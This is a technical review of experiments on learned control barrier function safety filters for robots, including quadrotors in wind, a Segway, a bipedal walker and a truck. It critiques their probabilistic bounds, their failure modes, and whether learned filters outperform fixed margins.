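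Even with known constants, the second bound was very cautious. In the single-obstacle simulations, the online version with finite differences settled 5 to 18 centimetres from the obstacle, depending on the disturbance. With the Lipschitz bound, it settled 1.1 to 2.7 metres away. The gap between the two forbidden circles in the flight experiment was only 1 metre wide, so a margin that large would have prevented the quadrotor from flying the figure-eight.

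The theorem also appears not to match the data behind it. The proof compares the predicted and true paths at two moments one second apart, without resetting the prediction in between, while the conformal calculation measures q over a single time step. Suppose the learned acceleration is wrong by a constant 1 metre per second squared. After a hundredth of a second, the predicted velocity is off by 0.01 metres per second, so q is about 0.01. If neither the learned nor the true residual varies, L_h and L_t are zero, and the formula gives an error limit of 0.02 metres per second squared, a fiftieth of the true error. In the simulations, the first term was probably large enough to hide the problem.

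The filter used in flight therefore had a bound that was statistical in form, with a formula for computing D from recent data. But the bound depended on an estimate of unknown quality, and neither of its two derivations shows that D was large enough for this quadrotor in this wind.

### A falling drone and a swinging load

In *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety*, Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues (2023) trained a network once, on about two minutes of flight with a human pilot, and did not update it afterward, whereas the Crazyflie's filter had to adapt as the wind changed. The network is a conditional variational autoencoder, the same type that Yang and colleagues later used on a humanoid. In both cases, the barrier condition applies to the expected value of h.

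The task was to stay off the ground. As with the Segway's tilt, height alone isn't enough for this, so the barrier function also includes vertical speed:

h = C − (weighted squares of height error and vertical speed) − λ(1 − cos θ)

Here C and λ are constants and θ is the tilt. The last term shrinks the safe set so that the drone has to be closer to upright near the limit, because a drone lying on its side can't push upwards.

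In the first test, the drone hovered at about 2 metres, then the ordinary controller commanded zero thrust and the filter had to stop the fall. Cosner and colleagues ran at least 50 trials for each of four filters, far more than most hardware experiments of this kind. With only the nominal model, h went below zero almost immediately, because the model was inaccurate about the thrust and the effect of the air near the ground. The other three filters kept h above zero in a plot of the average and one standard deviation. One used the autoencoder, another used an ordinary neural network that predicts a single error for each state, and the third used a single average and spread calculated from the whole data set.

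The ordinary network and the autoencoder behaved almost identically. Cosner and colleagues conclude that simple regression is good enough when the model error varies little at a given state. This supports the approach Taylor and colleagues took on the Segway.

In the second test, a 0.55-kilogram load hung below the drone on a line and sometimes swung out to nearly 90 degrees. The filter had no information about the load's position. In two drops with the same network input, the load could therefore pull the drone left in one and right in the other, and a network that makes one prediction per state can only predict something in between. With the ordinary network, h went below zero. With the autoencoder there were no violations, because the large estimated spread made the filter keep more distance. Cosner and colleagues plot the average of 14 trajectories. If all 14 used the autoencoder, the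 true violation rate could still be as high as 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The result fits the physical explanation well, and comparing two learned filters is more informative than comparing a learned filter with one that uses no learning. But the autoencoder's filter allowed for uncertainty and the ordinary network's didn't. An ordinary network with a fixed extra margin, which the load test didn't include, might also have succeeded.

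#### What the probability formula allows

Cosner and colleagues use a different formula from the one in the humanoid experiment. If the expected next h is always at least αh, the probability P of leaving the safe set within K steps obeys

P ≤ 1 − (h₀/M)·α^K

where α is a number between 0 and 1, h₀ is the starting value of h, and M is the largest value h can take. Their simulated drone flew for 2 seconds at 333 steps per second with α = 0.9975. With h₀ equal to M, the best possible start, the formula gives 81 per cent. It therefore permits a crash in four out of five flights.

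They acknowledge that the formula is loose, in part because it doesn't account for the small spread of the error during most of the flight. The bound can hold in every test and still be too loose to give a useful estimate of the risk. The load test used an α of 0.995, which loosens the condition by letting h fall faster. After 600 steps, or 2 seconds at the onboard solver's 300 steps per second, the bound is at least 95 per cent.

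The load also breaks an assumption of the theorem. The condition on the average has to hold given everything that has happened so far, but a load swinging to the left now will still be pulling left a hundredth of a second later. The pulls may cancel when averaged over many flights, but within one flight the load pulls in the same direction for many steps in a row. The absence of violations is therefore evidence about the filter and its settings, and the formula adds almost nothing to that evidence.

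### Gaussian processes in simulation

Gaussian-process intervals would be a natural alternative, because their guarantee can hold for all states at once. In *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017) proposed learning a quadrotor's dynamics with Gaussian processes while it flies. The quadrotor starts in a small region that the barrier certifies as safe with high probability. It flies to the states in that region where the model is most uncertain, and the new data allow the region to grow. They tested the method only in simulation.

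*Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (2023) also includes a numerical simulation of a quadrotor whose thrust depends on its height above the ground. The filter has to learn this dependence. Neither study shows whether such a method would work with sensor noise, radio delays and real airflow.

### Flights with a learned barrier

In *Gaussian Process Implicit Surfaces as Control Barrier Functions for Safe Robot Navigation*, Khan, Ibuki and Chatterjee (2025) flew a Crazyflie with a Gaussian process that described an obstacle, an IKEA chair, rather than the dynamics. The dynamics model was fixed and took acceleration commands. Since the Crazyflie can't carry a depth sensor, they took points on the chair's surface from a 3D computer model. From these, the Gaussian process learned a function that is zero on the surface, positive outside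 and negative inside.

They sent the quadrotor on three paths that led through the chair: diagonally between the legs, straight through two legs, and through the headrest. It flew around the chair each time, and h never went below zero. The quadrotor also avoided the chair with a version of the Gaussian process that summarises the data using a third as many points, which cut the calculation time from 11 to 6.5 milliseconds.

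The barrier function was

h = μ + 4σ²

where μ is the predicted value and σ² its variance. Khan and colleagues call the variance term a safety margin and don't derive the factor 4. However, adding the variance makes h larger where the data are sparse, so a hole in the surface data would look safer than it is. Subtracting it would cause a different problem. Far from the chair, μ returns to zero and the variance is at its highest, so the whole room would count as unsafe. Their formulas for the derivatives of h do subtract the variance, and it isn't clear which version flew. It probably made little difference here, because the computer model covered the whole chair.

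*How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) uses learning for a harder problem, the limits on what a robot's motors can do. In its example, a cart that must avoid a wall can accelerate or brake by at most 1 unit. With the usual hand-written function ψ = h' + k₁h, every positive k₁ requires more braking than the cart has in some states. Only k₁ = 0 is valid, which prevents the cart from moving toward the wall at all. Pan and colleagues also used hand-written distance barriers in their flights, but the commanded speed never exceeded about 0.7 metres per second, so the motor limits probably didn't matter.

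The method starts with any existing controller. A computer simulates the controller from many states and records how close each run comes to breaking a safety limit or, if it breaks the limit, the largest violation. A neural network learns to predict this worst future value, and the prediction serves as the barrier function. If the prediction is exact, an acceptable command always exists inside the safe set, because the original controller's command is acceptable there. The filtered controller can then replace the original, and repeating the procedure usually enlarges the safe set. In a simulation with two quadrotors, two rounds brought the share of unsafe starting states close to zero.

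On hardware, two custom drones had to circle while staying within communication range of each other and avoiding Spot, a four-legged robot that walked through their path. In snapshots from So and colleagues, the drones avoid Spot and stay in range, but the researchers don't report the number of runs or any values of the barrier function. They also state that they can't claim any safety guarantee without verifying the trained network.

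The method learns its barrier h from simulated runs, so an error in the simulator's equations of motion carries over into h. So and colleagues list the need for an accurate model as a limitation and warn that model errors could make the filter unsafe on a real robot. They report that this wasn't a major issue in their flights, but they didn't measure how far the drones' motion departed from the model.

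## Which failures appeared while the model was being learned?

Hardware tests showed four kinds of failure. Training runs violated the barrier, new networks arrived too late, sensor noise got into the training data, and filters that update only at intervals made the command oscillate. The evidence for three other kinds comes from simulations or the researchers' warnings: commands whose effects the data can't separate, states missing from the data, and filters that find no acceptable command.

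### Training runs that broke the barrier

Taylor and colleagues trained the Segway's networks on runs in which it exceeded the tilt-rate limit even with a filter running. AMBER-3M's feet also stepped outside the virtual stones before learning. Learning protected only the later runs, so the method suits robots whose early violations do little harm.

One remedy is to record the data with a more cautious filter. For their first flights in wind, Pan and colleagues trained a network on 350 seconds of data from a filter with no allowance for model error, the same filter that broke the barrier about a third of the time in the windiest parts of the circle. *Neural Barriers* instead recorded its first training flight with the robust filter, which hardly ever crossed the boundary. However, a cautious filter collects little data near the boundary, where the corrected filter will later mostly operate.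 The quadrotor stayed 27 centimetres from the boundary on average with the robust filter, and 14 centimetres with the filter trained on that data. This difference is small compared with the width of the airstream, but a larger one could have taken the quadrotor into conditions absent from the training data.

Other groups avoided the problem by training on walks without obstacles, on flights with a human pilot or in a simulator.

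### Commands whose effects the data can't separate

The projected disturbance has the form b + a·u, and a filter that changes the command needs both a and b. Suppose the command u is 2 throughout training and the measured error in h' is always 1. Then b = 1 with a = 0 and b = 0 with a = 0.5 both fit the data perfectly. At u = −2, however, the first pair predicts an error of +1 and the second predicts −1.

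Suppose the nominal model predicts h' = u, and the barrier condition currently requires h' to be at least −1.5. With the first pair, the filter accepts any command down to −2.5. If the second pair is correct, a command of −2.5 gives h' = −3.75, so h falls 2.5 times as fast as the condition allows. Both pairs fit the data equally well, so the training error does not reveal the problem.

The data can separate a from b only if the robot issues different commands in the same state. Otherwise, b can offset any error in a at every state, because both can vary with the state, and longer recordings don't help. Taylor and colleagues' algorithm provides some of this variety, because the trust weights change the command from one episode to the next. But the physical Segway used one filter for all three training episodes, so only the changing speed target and random noise varied the command.

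A walking robot has even less freedom, because it needs a specific pattern of torques to stay upright. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues warn that under-determined fits often have low training error but control the robot poorly, though they don't document a run in which this happened. They used a single error term per barrier, so they no longer had to separate a from b.

*Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2021) keeps both terms and uses a Gaussian process to estimate their uncertainty. Each term gets its own kernel, so the predicted error is linear in the command and its variance is quadratic.

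In the example above, suppose that before the robot collects data, a and b are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the measurements have no noise. After the robot measures an error of 1 at u = 2, the best estimates are b = 0.2 and a = 0.4. The standard deviation of the predicted error is then zero at u = 2. At u = −2, the prediction is −0.6 with a standard deviation of 1.8, so the range within one standard deviation contains both +1 and −1. The Gaussian process can't determine which pair is right, but it makes the filter more cautious about commands that differ from those in the data.

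### States and conditions missing from the data

Taylor and colleagues worked in episodes because a corrected filter can take the robot into unfamiliar states, but they don't report that this caused trouble on the Segway.

The closest thing to a test is a simulation in the first wind study. The robot had to follow a circle with a radius of 2 metres while staying at least 3 metres from its centre, so the filter always opposed the ordinary controller. Pan and colleagues trained a network beforehand on 40 seconds of data. When an unknown force pulled the robot steadily towards the centre, h stayed above zero. When the force alternated between inward and outward, h was below zero 68.5 per cent of the time. The lowest value of h in each trial, averaged over ten trials, corresponds to a position 16 centimetres inside the forbidden region.

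The alternating force repeats every 6.3 seconds, and the target takes 12.6 seconds per lap, so a robot that keeps pace with the target meets the same force at the same place on every lap. A network that depends only on the state can learn such a pattern. The violations may therefore have less to do with the force changing over time than with states missing from the training data. Without learning, the same force pushed the robot about half a metre into the forbidden region, whereas the corrected filter kept it much closer to the boundary, where there may have been little data. A simple lack of accuracy could also explain the violations.

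In *Neural Barriers*, Pan and colleagues criticise filters trained before deployment, including those of Taylor and colleagues, for making large errors when conditions change. The paper reports no measurements of such errors on the Segway, and its own flights don't test the criticism because the fans stayed in fixed positions.

Besides pooling data, phasing in new filters and retraining in flight, the groups considered two other remedies. Pan and colleagues penalised large network weights, which discourages extreme predictions. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues proposed keeping the robot close to states it has already visited, but left this to future work.

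### Networks that arrive too late

A network trained during a run always models the dynamics as they were in the recent past. Training a large model alongside the controller makes the start slow and noisy, which Pan and colleagues call "learning delay."

In one of their simulations, adding online learning caused the robot to enter the forbidden region. An unknown force pushed the robot away from it. Without learning, the filter did not account for this force, which held the robot about 37 centimetres outside the boundary, with no violations. With learning, h was below zero 37.7 per cent of the time, and its lowest value corresponded to the robot being 28 centimetres inside the boundary. A filter that accounts for an outward force lets the robot move closer, so overestimating the force early on can let the robot cross the boundary.

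Training was slow compared with the time the real quadrotor spent in the wind. In the simulations, the controller took 2.35 milliseconds per step with networks of the size used in flight, but training on 10 seconds of data took 1.33 seconds. At the commanded pace, the quadrotor needed 1.6 seconds to cross each eighth of the circle where the wind had the most effect. If training took as long in flight, a network trained on the whole crossing would not have been ready until the quadrotor was well past that section.

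The network could still have helped on the next lap, 12.6 seconds later. But the training buffer held only the last 10 seconds, so when the quadrotor returned to the same place, the data from its previous visit were gone. The network in use at that point may have been trained on some of those data, but later networks were not. This could be one reason online learning did slightly worse than no learning in the share of time spent in violation. It can't fully explain the result, because the quadrotor followed the boundary more closely after the first minute. For *Neural Barriers*, Pan and colleagues extended the buffer to 60 seconds, more than two laps of the new course.

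Pan and colleagues also added the error limit D to cover the delay. In the simulation with the outward force, the new filter had no violations, but they had also raised the gains from 2 to 3, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. On the real quadrotor, they found that waiting for more data before using the first network made the start of the flight more stable, although the quadrotor had to rely on a filter without a learned correction for those first 20 seconds.

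### Noise in the measured rate of h

Taylor and colleagues calculated h' from successive values of h. This amplifies noise, and recording h more often makes each calculated rate less accurate. If each value of h can be wrong by up to 1 millimetre, the rate can be wrong by up to 0.2 metres per second when the computer records h 100 times a second, and by up to 2 metres per second when it records h 1,000 times a second.

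The problem is worse for barriers of relative degree two, such as those on the foot positions of AMBER-3M, because the learned term corrects a second derivative. If the computer has to calculate that derivative from positions alone, the same 1-millimetre error at 100 measurements a second can become an error of 40 metres per second squared. Measuring joint speeds with a separate sensor would reduce the error because the computer would only need to differentiate once.

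Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues smoothed the record of h before differentiating it, and trained the network on the mean absolute error rather than the squared error to limit the influence of outliers. Suppose a robot visits the same state five times, and the measured error in h' is 0.1 on four visits and 5.1 on the fifth because of a sensor glitch. A single prediction of 1.1 minimizes the squared error, while 0.1 minimizes the absolute error. If a real impact caused the 5.1 instead, a prediction of 0.1 would miss an effect that the filter needs to account for. Smoothing has the same drawback, because it can flatten a brief impact along with the noise.

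Castañeda and colleagues also estimate each rate from the difference between two states, but they assign it to the midpoint between them. This makes sense because the difference describes the average motion over the interval. Using the midpoint doesn't remove sensor noise.

Pan and colleagues had to smooth the residuals in the *Neural Barriers* flights, which is direct evidence that such noise occurred on hardware. None of the groups reports how many barrier violations the noise caused.

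### When the filter finds no acceptable command

A filter with one barrier and no limits on the command can always find an acceptable command as long as the command has some effect on h'. If the filter has to allow for uncertainty in that effect, it may not find one, because a stronger command may increase the uncertainty in h' by more than it raises h'.

Let v be the amount by which the barrier condition would be satisfied with no command, according to the best estimate, and let w be the estimated effect of one unit of command on h'. The filter allows for an error of r in v and q in w. If these two errors are independent, a command u is acceptable when

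v + wu ≥ √(r² + q²u²)

With w = 1 and q = 0.5, a large enough command always satisfies this inequality. If q is 1.5 instead, the right-hand side eventually grows faster than the left, and with r = 1 an acceptable command exists only when v is at least about 0.75. A robot with v = 0.5 therefore has no acceptable command, although a filter that ignored the uncertainty would classify it as safe even without a command.

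Castañeda and colleagues prove the exact condition for an acceptable command to exist in the general case, with several inputs and correlated errors. They also give a simpler test that the computer can run before looking for a command. If the command's estimated effect exceeds its uncertainty in at least one direction, an acceptable command exists. They suggest using the test to choose which data to keep.

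The proof covers a single barrier and assumes the command can be arbitrarily large. A car could pass the test and still need more braking force than its tyres can deliver.

The problem appeared in a simulation of adaptive cruise control. The car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind a car travelling at 14 metres per second, while the ordinary controller was set to reach 24. The car's true mass was 3,300 kilograms, twice the 1,650 in the nominal model, so the brakes slowed it only half as much as the model predicted. The true rolling resistance was also twice the nominal value. With the nominal filter, the car violated the barrier after about 7 seconds.

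Castañeda and colleagues trained a Gaussian process on the data from that run and used it in the next one. They stopped a run if the filter found no acceptable command or the car violated the barrier. With a 95 per cent confidence bound, every interrupted run stopped because the filter found no acceptable command, before the car had violated the barrier. Each run added data and enlarged the region where acceptable commands existed, and the seventh run finished without interruption. By then the Gaussian process had 189 data points, and the car behaved almost as it would have with a filter that used the true model.

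When the filter found no acceptable command, the remedy was to collect more data, which works in a simulation because the researchers can stop and restart it. A car on the road still needs a command at that moment, and Castañeda and colleagues don't specify one. In the hardware experiment with the Mars-landscape car, the filter could still return a command because it was allowed to violate the barrier condition at a penalty.

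Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues assumed that some command would always satisfy both of their barriers, and they report that this held in every simulation and hardware experiment. Such reports are rare, and this one is useful because AMBER-3M had to satisfy both barriers at once. However, their learned term had no uncertainty interval, so the problem in the cruise-control simulation could not arise.

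In *Neural Barriers*, the filter could be left with no acceptable command after a new network arrives. The software empties the error buffer at that point, and with a 90 per cent target, the conformal formula gives an infinite D until the buffer holds at least nine errors. At the stated rates, the filter collects only 12 errors between recalculations of D. If D is recalculated before the buffer holds nine, no command is acceptable until the next recalculation, a tenth of a second later. Pan and colleagues don't say how their software handles this.

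### Sampling, delay and chattering

The barrier theorem assumes that the filter adjusts the command continuously. A real filter calculates a command and holds it until the next update, which can cause a violation even with a perfect model. Suppose the cart's filter updates every 0.167 seconds and k is 10 per second. When the cart is 0.3 metres from the line, the filter allows 3 metres per second. At that speed, the cart travels half a metre before the next update and ends up 0.2 metres past the line. It would not overshoot if k were below about 6 per second.

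Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, study a less obvious problem with barriers that include speed. They flew a Crazyflie quadrotor that could move only up and down, with a fixed model and no learning. The barrier function was

h = 1 − 1.31(z − 1.125)² − 4v²

where z is the height in metres and v the vertical speed in metres per second. The safe set is an ellipse that allows heights from about 0.25 to 2 metres at zero speed.

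The effect of thrust on h' is proportional to v, so at zero speed thrust has no effect on h' and the filter accepts any command. In continuous time this would be harmless, because the filter would become active again as soon as the quadrotor moved, but the real filter updated only every 0.167 seconds. The ordinary controller commanded 5 per cent less thrust than the quadrotor needed to hover, which is enough to produce a downward speed of 8 centimetres per second in one update interval. The filter then has to correct strongly, which brings the speed back towards zero, where the filter becomes inactive again.

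This rapid switching is called chattering. On the quadrotor, the thrust jumped between 14 per cent below the hovering level and 37 per cent above it, and the quadrotor left the safe set. The same happened in a simulation with 1,000 updates per second, where the filter used the exact equations of the simulated quadrotor. Model error can't explain that result, so learning a better model would not have helped.

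Brunke and colleagues tested three remedies on the quadrotor:

| Remedy | Chattering | Safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Favour a backup command, here hovering, when thrust has little effect on h' | Much weaker, from 0.16 per cent of the weight below hovering thrust to 2 per cent above | No violation |
| Rotate the ellipse by 30 degrees | None seen | No violation of the rotated set |
| Replace the ellipse with five straight-line limits | None seen | Brief violations of the new set, none of the original |

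Each remedy has a drawback. The backup command must eventually bring the robot back to states where the filter works, or the robot will stay on the backup indefinitely. A rotated ellipse allows some states that the original excluded, so someone must check again that an acceptable command exists throughout it. The straight-line limits excluded a large part of the original safe set. Brunke and colleagues suggest that model error or the long sampling time caused the brief violations. They show one trajectory for each filter, which is enough to demonstrate that the remedies can work but not how reliably.

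The Segway's ellipse of tilt and tilt rate has the same weakness at zero tilt rate. The input is lost there, and the argument that this does no harm holds only in continuous time.

Learning can also create such states. If the nominal effect of the command on h' is 1 and the network estimates a as −0.95, the corrected effect is 0.05. The filter then needs a command 20 times as large to make up the same shortfall. These states can move whenever the network changes. Brunke and colleagues warn that finding them may take too much computation when a system adapts online, and they recommend using the backup command then. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) addresses the same problem by combining several barriers, and derives an upper limit on the sampling time that ensures safety.

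Delays in communication and calculation have a similar effect, because the robot acts on a command that was correct for an earlier state. Emam and colleagues partly blamed network delays for the violations in the Robotarium. The error intervals kept the robots there further apart but did not shorten the delays.

### Runs that may be missing from the papers

Nobody knows how common these failures are, because papers seldom report failed runs. Taylor and colleagues' first Segway paper, the AMBER-3M paper and both papers on flights in wind mention no crash, aborted run or discarded episode on hardware. There may have been none, but a small quadrotor beside a fan and a biped that can't balance while standing still are both likely to fall sometimes, and a paper about a new method has little room for such details.

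The simulated AMBER-3M robot fell after missing a stone by 2 centimetres. The worst violation on hardware before learning was more than four times as large, but Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues don't say whether the robot fell, was caught or kept walking.

Averages over several trials can also leave out failures. Pan and colleagues report ten trials per filter in one set of flights and five in the other, but don't say whether these were all the flights they started. If a group started seven flights, two crashed early because of a poor first network, and the table covered only the five that finished, the table would show no crashes even though 29 per cent of the flights ended in one.

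Experimenters can have good reasons to discard a run, such as an empty battery or lost camera tracking. But cameras can lose track of a quadrotor because it is tumbling, so excluding every flight with lost tracking would also exclude some crashes.

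## Did learning do better than a fixed margin would have?

For most of these robots, the answer is unknown, because the hardware tests usually compared the learned filter with one that used the nominal model and made no allowance for its error. Such a test can show that the error mattered and that learning reduced it, but learning is worth the trouble only if it also does better than a fixed margin. For example, the cart that moves 0.2 metres per second faster than commanded stops 20 centimetres past the line, and moving the line back by 20 centimetres fixes that without any data.

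### What a fair comparison would look like

A fair comparison runs both filters several times each on the same robot, with the same task and starting states. Three runs each is barely enough. If violations occurred in three of the six runs at random, all three would be runs of the fixed-margin filter one time in 20.

The competing filter also has to be properly tuned. In one simulation by Pan and colleagues, a tuned adaptive filter never let h fall below zero, but with a different adaptation gain h was below zero 94 per cent of the time. Experimenters should tune both filters with about the same effort, using runs separate from the comparison itself.

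The fixed-margin filter should also be designed with the data used to train the network. An engineer can calculate the average error in those recordings and the largest departure from that average, then use the average as a constant correction and the largest departure to set the margin.

Any filter can avoid violations by keeping the robot far from everything, so the results should include lost performance as well as violations. Ideally, the experimenters would try several margins for each filter and compare how much performance each filter loses at its smallest safe margin.

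Yamaguchi and colleagues came close to this design, although none of their filters used learned dynamics. They rolled balls at a quadruped and compared a filter that plans ahead, an ordinary barrier filter, and the two in series, apparently with ten trials each. The robot avoided a ball moving at 1 metre per second in 100, 90 and 100 per cent of trials, respectively, and one moving at 1.5 metres per second in 60, 30 and 100 per cent. Tests with only the slower ball would have shown little difference between the filters.

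They also measured the lowest h and how efficiently the robot moved, and gave confidence intervals for most results. However, they calculated efficiency from successful trials only, which can make a filter that fails in difficult trials look more efficient than it is.

### A truck with a fixed allowance

*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) tested a fixed margin on a full-size truck without a trailer. The truck followed another vehicle that braked hard. The barrier function was the gap between the vehicles minus the gap defined as safe at their current speeds. The safe gap was about 21.5 metres when both drove at 16 metres per second, and 2 metres when both stood still.

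The filter assumed that the truck accelerates exactly as commanded. The real engine and brakes respond with a delay, and h consistently fell below zero. Instead of modelling the brakes better, Alan and colleagues added a reserve to the barrier condition:

predicted h' ≥ −kh + s²/ε

Here s is the change in h' per unit of commanded acceleration, and ε sets the size of the reserve. If the actual acceleration differs from the commanded one by at most δ, the true h' can be lower than predicted by at most |s|δ. Completing the square gives

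s²/ε − |s|δ ≥ −εδ²/4

for every s, so a constant ε guarantees that h never falls below −εδ²/(4k). A smaller ε makes the filter more cautious and the guarantee tighter.

A constant ε also makes the truck brake harder when it has plenty of room. Alan and colleagues therefore let it grow with h:

ε = ε₀e^(λh)

With ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, the reserve at 16 metres per second adds 0.4 metres per second squared of braking when the truck has 5 metres to spare, and 3.2 when it has none (h = 0).

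They took δ from earlier runs, where the commanded and actual accelerations differed by up to about 4 metres per second squared, and rounded it up to 4.5. No formula gave them ε₀ and λ, so they tried nine pairs with three runs each. To make the runs comparable, they fed the truck a recording of the other vehicle's motion. The table gives all nine results in metres, sorted by how much further back than intended the truck drove before the braking started:

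| ε₀ | λ | Extra following distance | Lowest measured h | Guaranteed lowest h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 25.43 | 22.09 | −40.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 6.19 | 2.99 | −151.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.70 | 0.35 | −4.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.69 | 1.02 | −202.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 4.34 | 0.78 | −7.01 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.54 | −0.45 | −253.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 3.07 | −0.86 | −7.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 2.22 | −1.03 | −5.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.22 | −1.27 | −3.80 |

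The truck stayed safe in every setting that added at least 4.3 metres to its following distance, and in none that added 3.5 metres or less. The difference between the extra distance and the lowest h is always between 3.2 and 4.4 metres, so each extra metre raised the lowest h by roughly a metre, whatever the values of ε₀ and λ. A fixed extra margin of 5 metres might have worked just as well, but the experiments didn't include one.

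The guarantees were a poor guide to how the truck behaved, because the settings with guarantees of −7 and −202.5 metres produced nearly identical runs. Alan and colleagues call the guarantees for λ = 0 nearly meaningless.

Given these results, even a perfect model of the brakes would have saved only about 4.3 metres on an intended gap of 25 metres. A network with only the gap and the speeds as inputs would probably have saved less, because the effect of a delay depends on recent commands. A network like the humanoid's, which also received the last four commands, would suit this error better.

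### A slower approach instead of a margin

Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*, used no extra term. Their filter calculates a safe velocity as if the robot could adopt it instantly, and a separate controller makes the robot follow that velocity. A low k protects the robot by giving it time to catch up with its commands. They prove that the robot stays safe if its velocity error starts small enough and shrinks exponentially at a rate higher than k.

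The cart whose drive has a time constant of one second overshot the line by 16 centimetres with k equal to 1. Lowering k to 0.25 prevented the overshoot, but the cart then took about 8 seconds instead of 2 to get within 10 centimetres of the line.

For this cart, a k just below the tracking rate of 1 per second isn't low enough. Similarly, in a simulation by Molnar and colleagues with the same tracking rate, the robot avoided two obstacles when k was 0.1 or 0.2 but not when it was 0.5 or 1. Their simple tracking controller reacts to the velocity error but doesn't anticipate changes in the safe velocity, so the error doesn't shrink the way the theorem requires.

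Molnar and colleagues used k = 0.2 per second in hardware experiments with both a racing drone and a quadruped. They chose the drone's value from a simulated response and say that a higher one might have worked. The quadruped avoided the obstacles by side-stepping in one experiment and by turning in another. Both robots were given the obstacle positions in advance and reached their goals safely. Molnar and colleagues don't report the number of runs, a comparison with another filter or the time lost, so the experiments show only that a simple method can work on two very different machines.

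A low k also makes a steady push more harmful. The cart on the sloping floor stopped 10 centimetres past the line with k equal to 1, and would stop 40 centimetres past it with k equal to 0.25. Lowering k is therefore a poor remedy for wind, which the filter can handle only with a margin or an estimate of the push.

### Estimating the disturbance as it happens

A disturbance observer provides such an estimate without a trained model. It compares the measured motion with the nominal prediction and keeps adjusting a running estimate of the difference:

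rate of change of estimate = L × (measured difference − estimate)

The barrier filter then adds the estimate to its prediction. A larger L makes the estimate follow changes faster but lets more sensor noise through. If the true disturbance changes by at most R per second, the estimate eventually lags behind it by no more than R/L, apart from noise. A designer who knows R can use R/L as the error limit.

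Unlike a trained network, an observer doesn't store how the push varies from place to place. Suppose the push on the cart grows by 0.4 metres per second over one metre of floor, and the cart crosses that metre in two seconds. The push then changes by 0.2 metres per second every second, and the estimate from an observer with L = 2 lags by up to 0.1 metres per second. With k = 1, covering that error requires a margin of 10 centimetres. A network trained on earlier crossings could predict the push at each point, as long as the floor hasn't changed.

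None of the main-group experiments used a disturbance observer as a baseline. The closest was the adaptive filter with a fixed matrix that Pan and colleagues flew on a quadrotor. It estimated a single constant push from the quadrotor's recent motion.

### What the main group compared

| Experiment | Rival on the same robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Segway (Taylor and colleagues) | Nominal model, no allowance | Only the rival violated the barrier |
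| Seven wheeled robots (Emam and colleagues) | Nominal model, no allowance | Only the rival violated the barriers, but it completed about twice as many manoeuvres |
| AMBER-3M (Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues) | Nominal model, no allowance | Learning reduced the worst violation but did not eliminate it |
| Humanoid (Yang and colleagues) | Barrier filter without the learned error | The rival collided or took almost twice as long |
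| Hopper (Compton and colleagues) | Nominal model; a correction simulated during the run | The nominal filter failed, and the simulated correction did as well as the network |
| Falling drone (Cosner and colleagues) | Nominal model; one average error and spread for all states | The nominal filter failed, and the constant values also kept h above zero |
| First quadrotor flights in wind | Nominal model, no allowance | Online learning was slightly worse, and training beforehand was better |
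| Second quadrotor flights in wind (Pan and colleagues) | One robust and two adaptive filters | Learning was less safe than the robust filter but closer to the obstacles, and much safer than the adaptive filters |

The hardware experiments with the car in the Mars landscape and with the brushbot included no other barrier filter for comparison. Simulations of that car and of AMBER-3M did test a fixed margin, which prevented violations but made the car follow its path poorly and AMBER-3M walk poorly.

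Only the experiments on the last three robots in the table, and perhaps the one on the humanoid, compared learning with another way of accounting for model error. The humanoid's plain filter was presumably more cautious in some runs than in others. For two of the last three robots, the simpler method also kept h above zero. The falling drone is the more informative of these two because it had far more trials and the simpler method used the same data as the networks. The drone's model error apparently varied too little between states for a network to have an advantage.

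The second set of wind flights comes closest to a fair comparison, with figures for both violations and distance. But the robust filter was tested at only one level of caution. With a somewhat less cautious setting, its results might have fallen within the learned filters' range on both measures.

The adaptive filters did poorly in these flights, but they may have needed only a small margin. The one that estimated a constant push had an average lowest h of −0.14, which is about 7 centimetres too close. Moving its barrier out by 7 centimetres would have raised its average distance from the original boundary from 6 centimetres to at most 13, assuming the wind there was about the same. That is near the lower end of the learned filters' range of 12 to 18 centimetres.

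This estimate is rough, because the worst of the five flights would need a larger margin. The same calculation for the simulations with an alternating force does not clearly favor either approach. Nobody flew the adaptive filter with such a margin, so its poor result does not show that the quadrotor needed a neural network.

### When learning is worth the trouble

Learning should help most when the error varies a lot between states and the robot has little room to spare. Suppose a constant correction leaves errors of up to 0.3 metres per second on the cart, and a network leaves at most 0.1. With k equal to 1, the network reduces the margin by 20 centimetres. It would reduce the margin by almost nothing if the error were nearly the same in every state.

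The clearest example comes from three single-obstacle simulations by Pan and colleagues. In all three, the unknown force grew in proportion to the distance from the obstacle's centre, and in one it also alternated in direction. The robot settled 1.6 to 3.1 metres from the obstacle with the robust filter, and 1 to 18 centimetres away with the learned filters that used the finite-difference error limit. Neither type of filter violated the barrier. The robust filter may have added to its own distance, because the further it pushed the robot back, the larger the force it had to allow for.

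The adaptive filter did even better than the learned ones in the first two simulations, settling almost exactly at the boundary without violations. Pan and colleagues had given it the correct form of the force, which an engineer usually wouldn't know. When the force alternated, h was below zero 42.5 per cent of the time with this filter, despite extensive tuning.

The researchers present the need for tuning as a weakness of adaptive filters, and their simulations support this, since the learned filters used the same settings throughout. But for the real quadrotor, they widened the network's layers from 16 to 64 neurons and changed the training buffer and the coverage level. They also had to decide how much data to collect before using the first network, and the two versions they flew differed clearly in time spent in violation.

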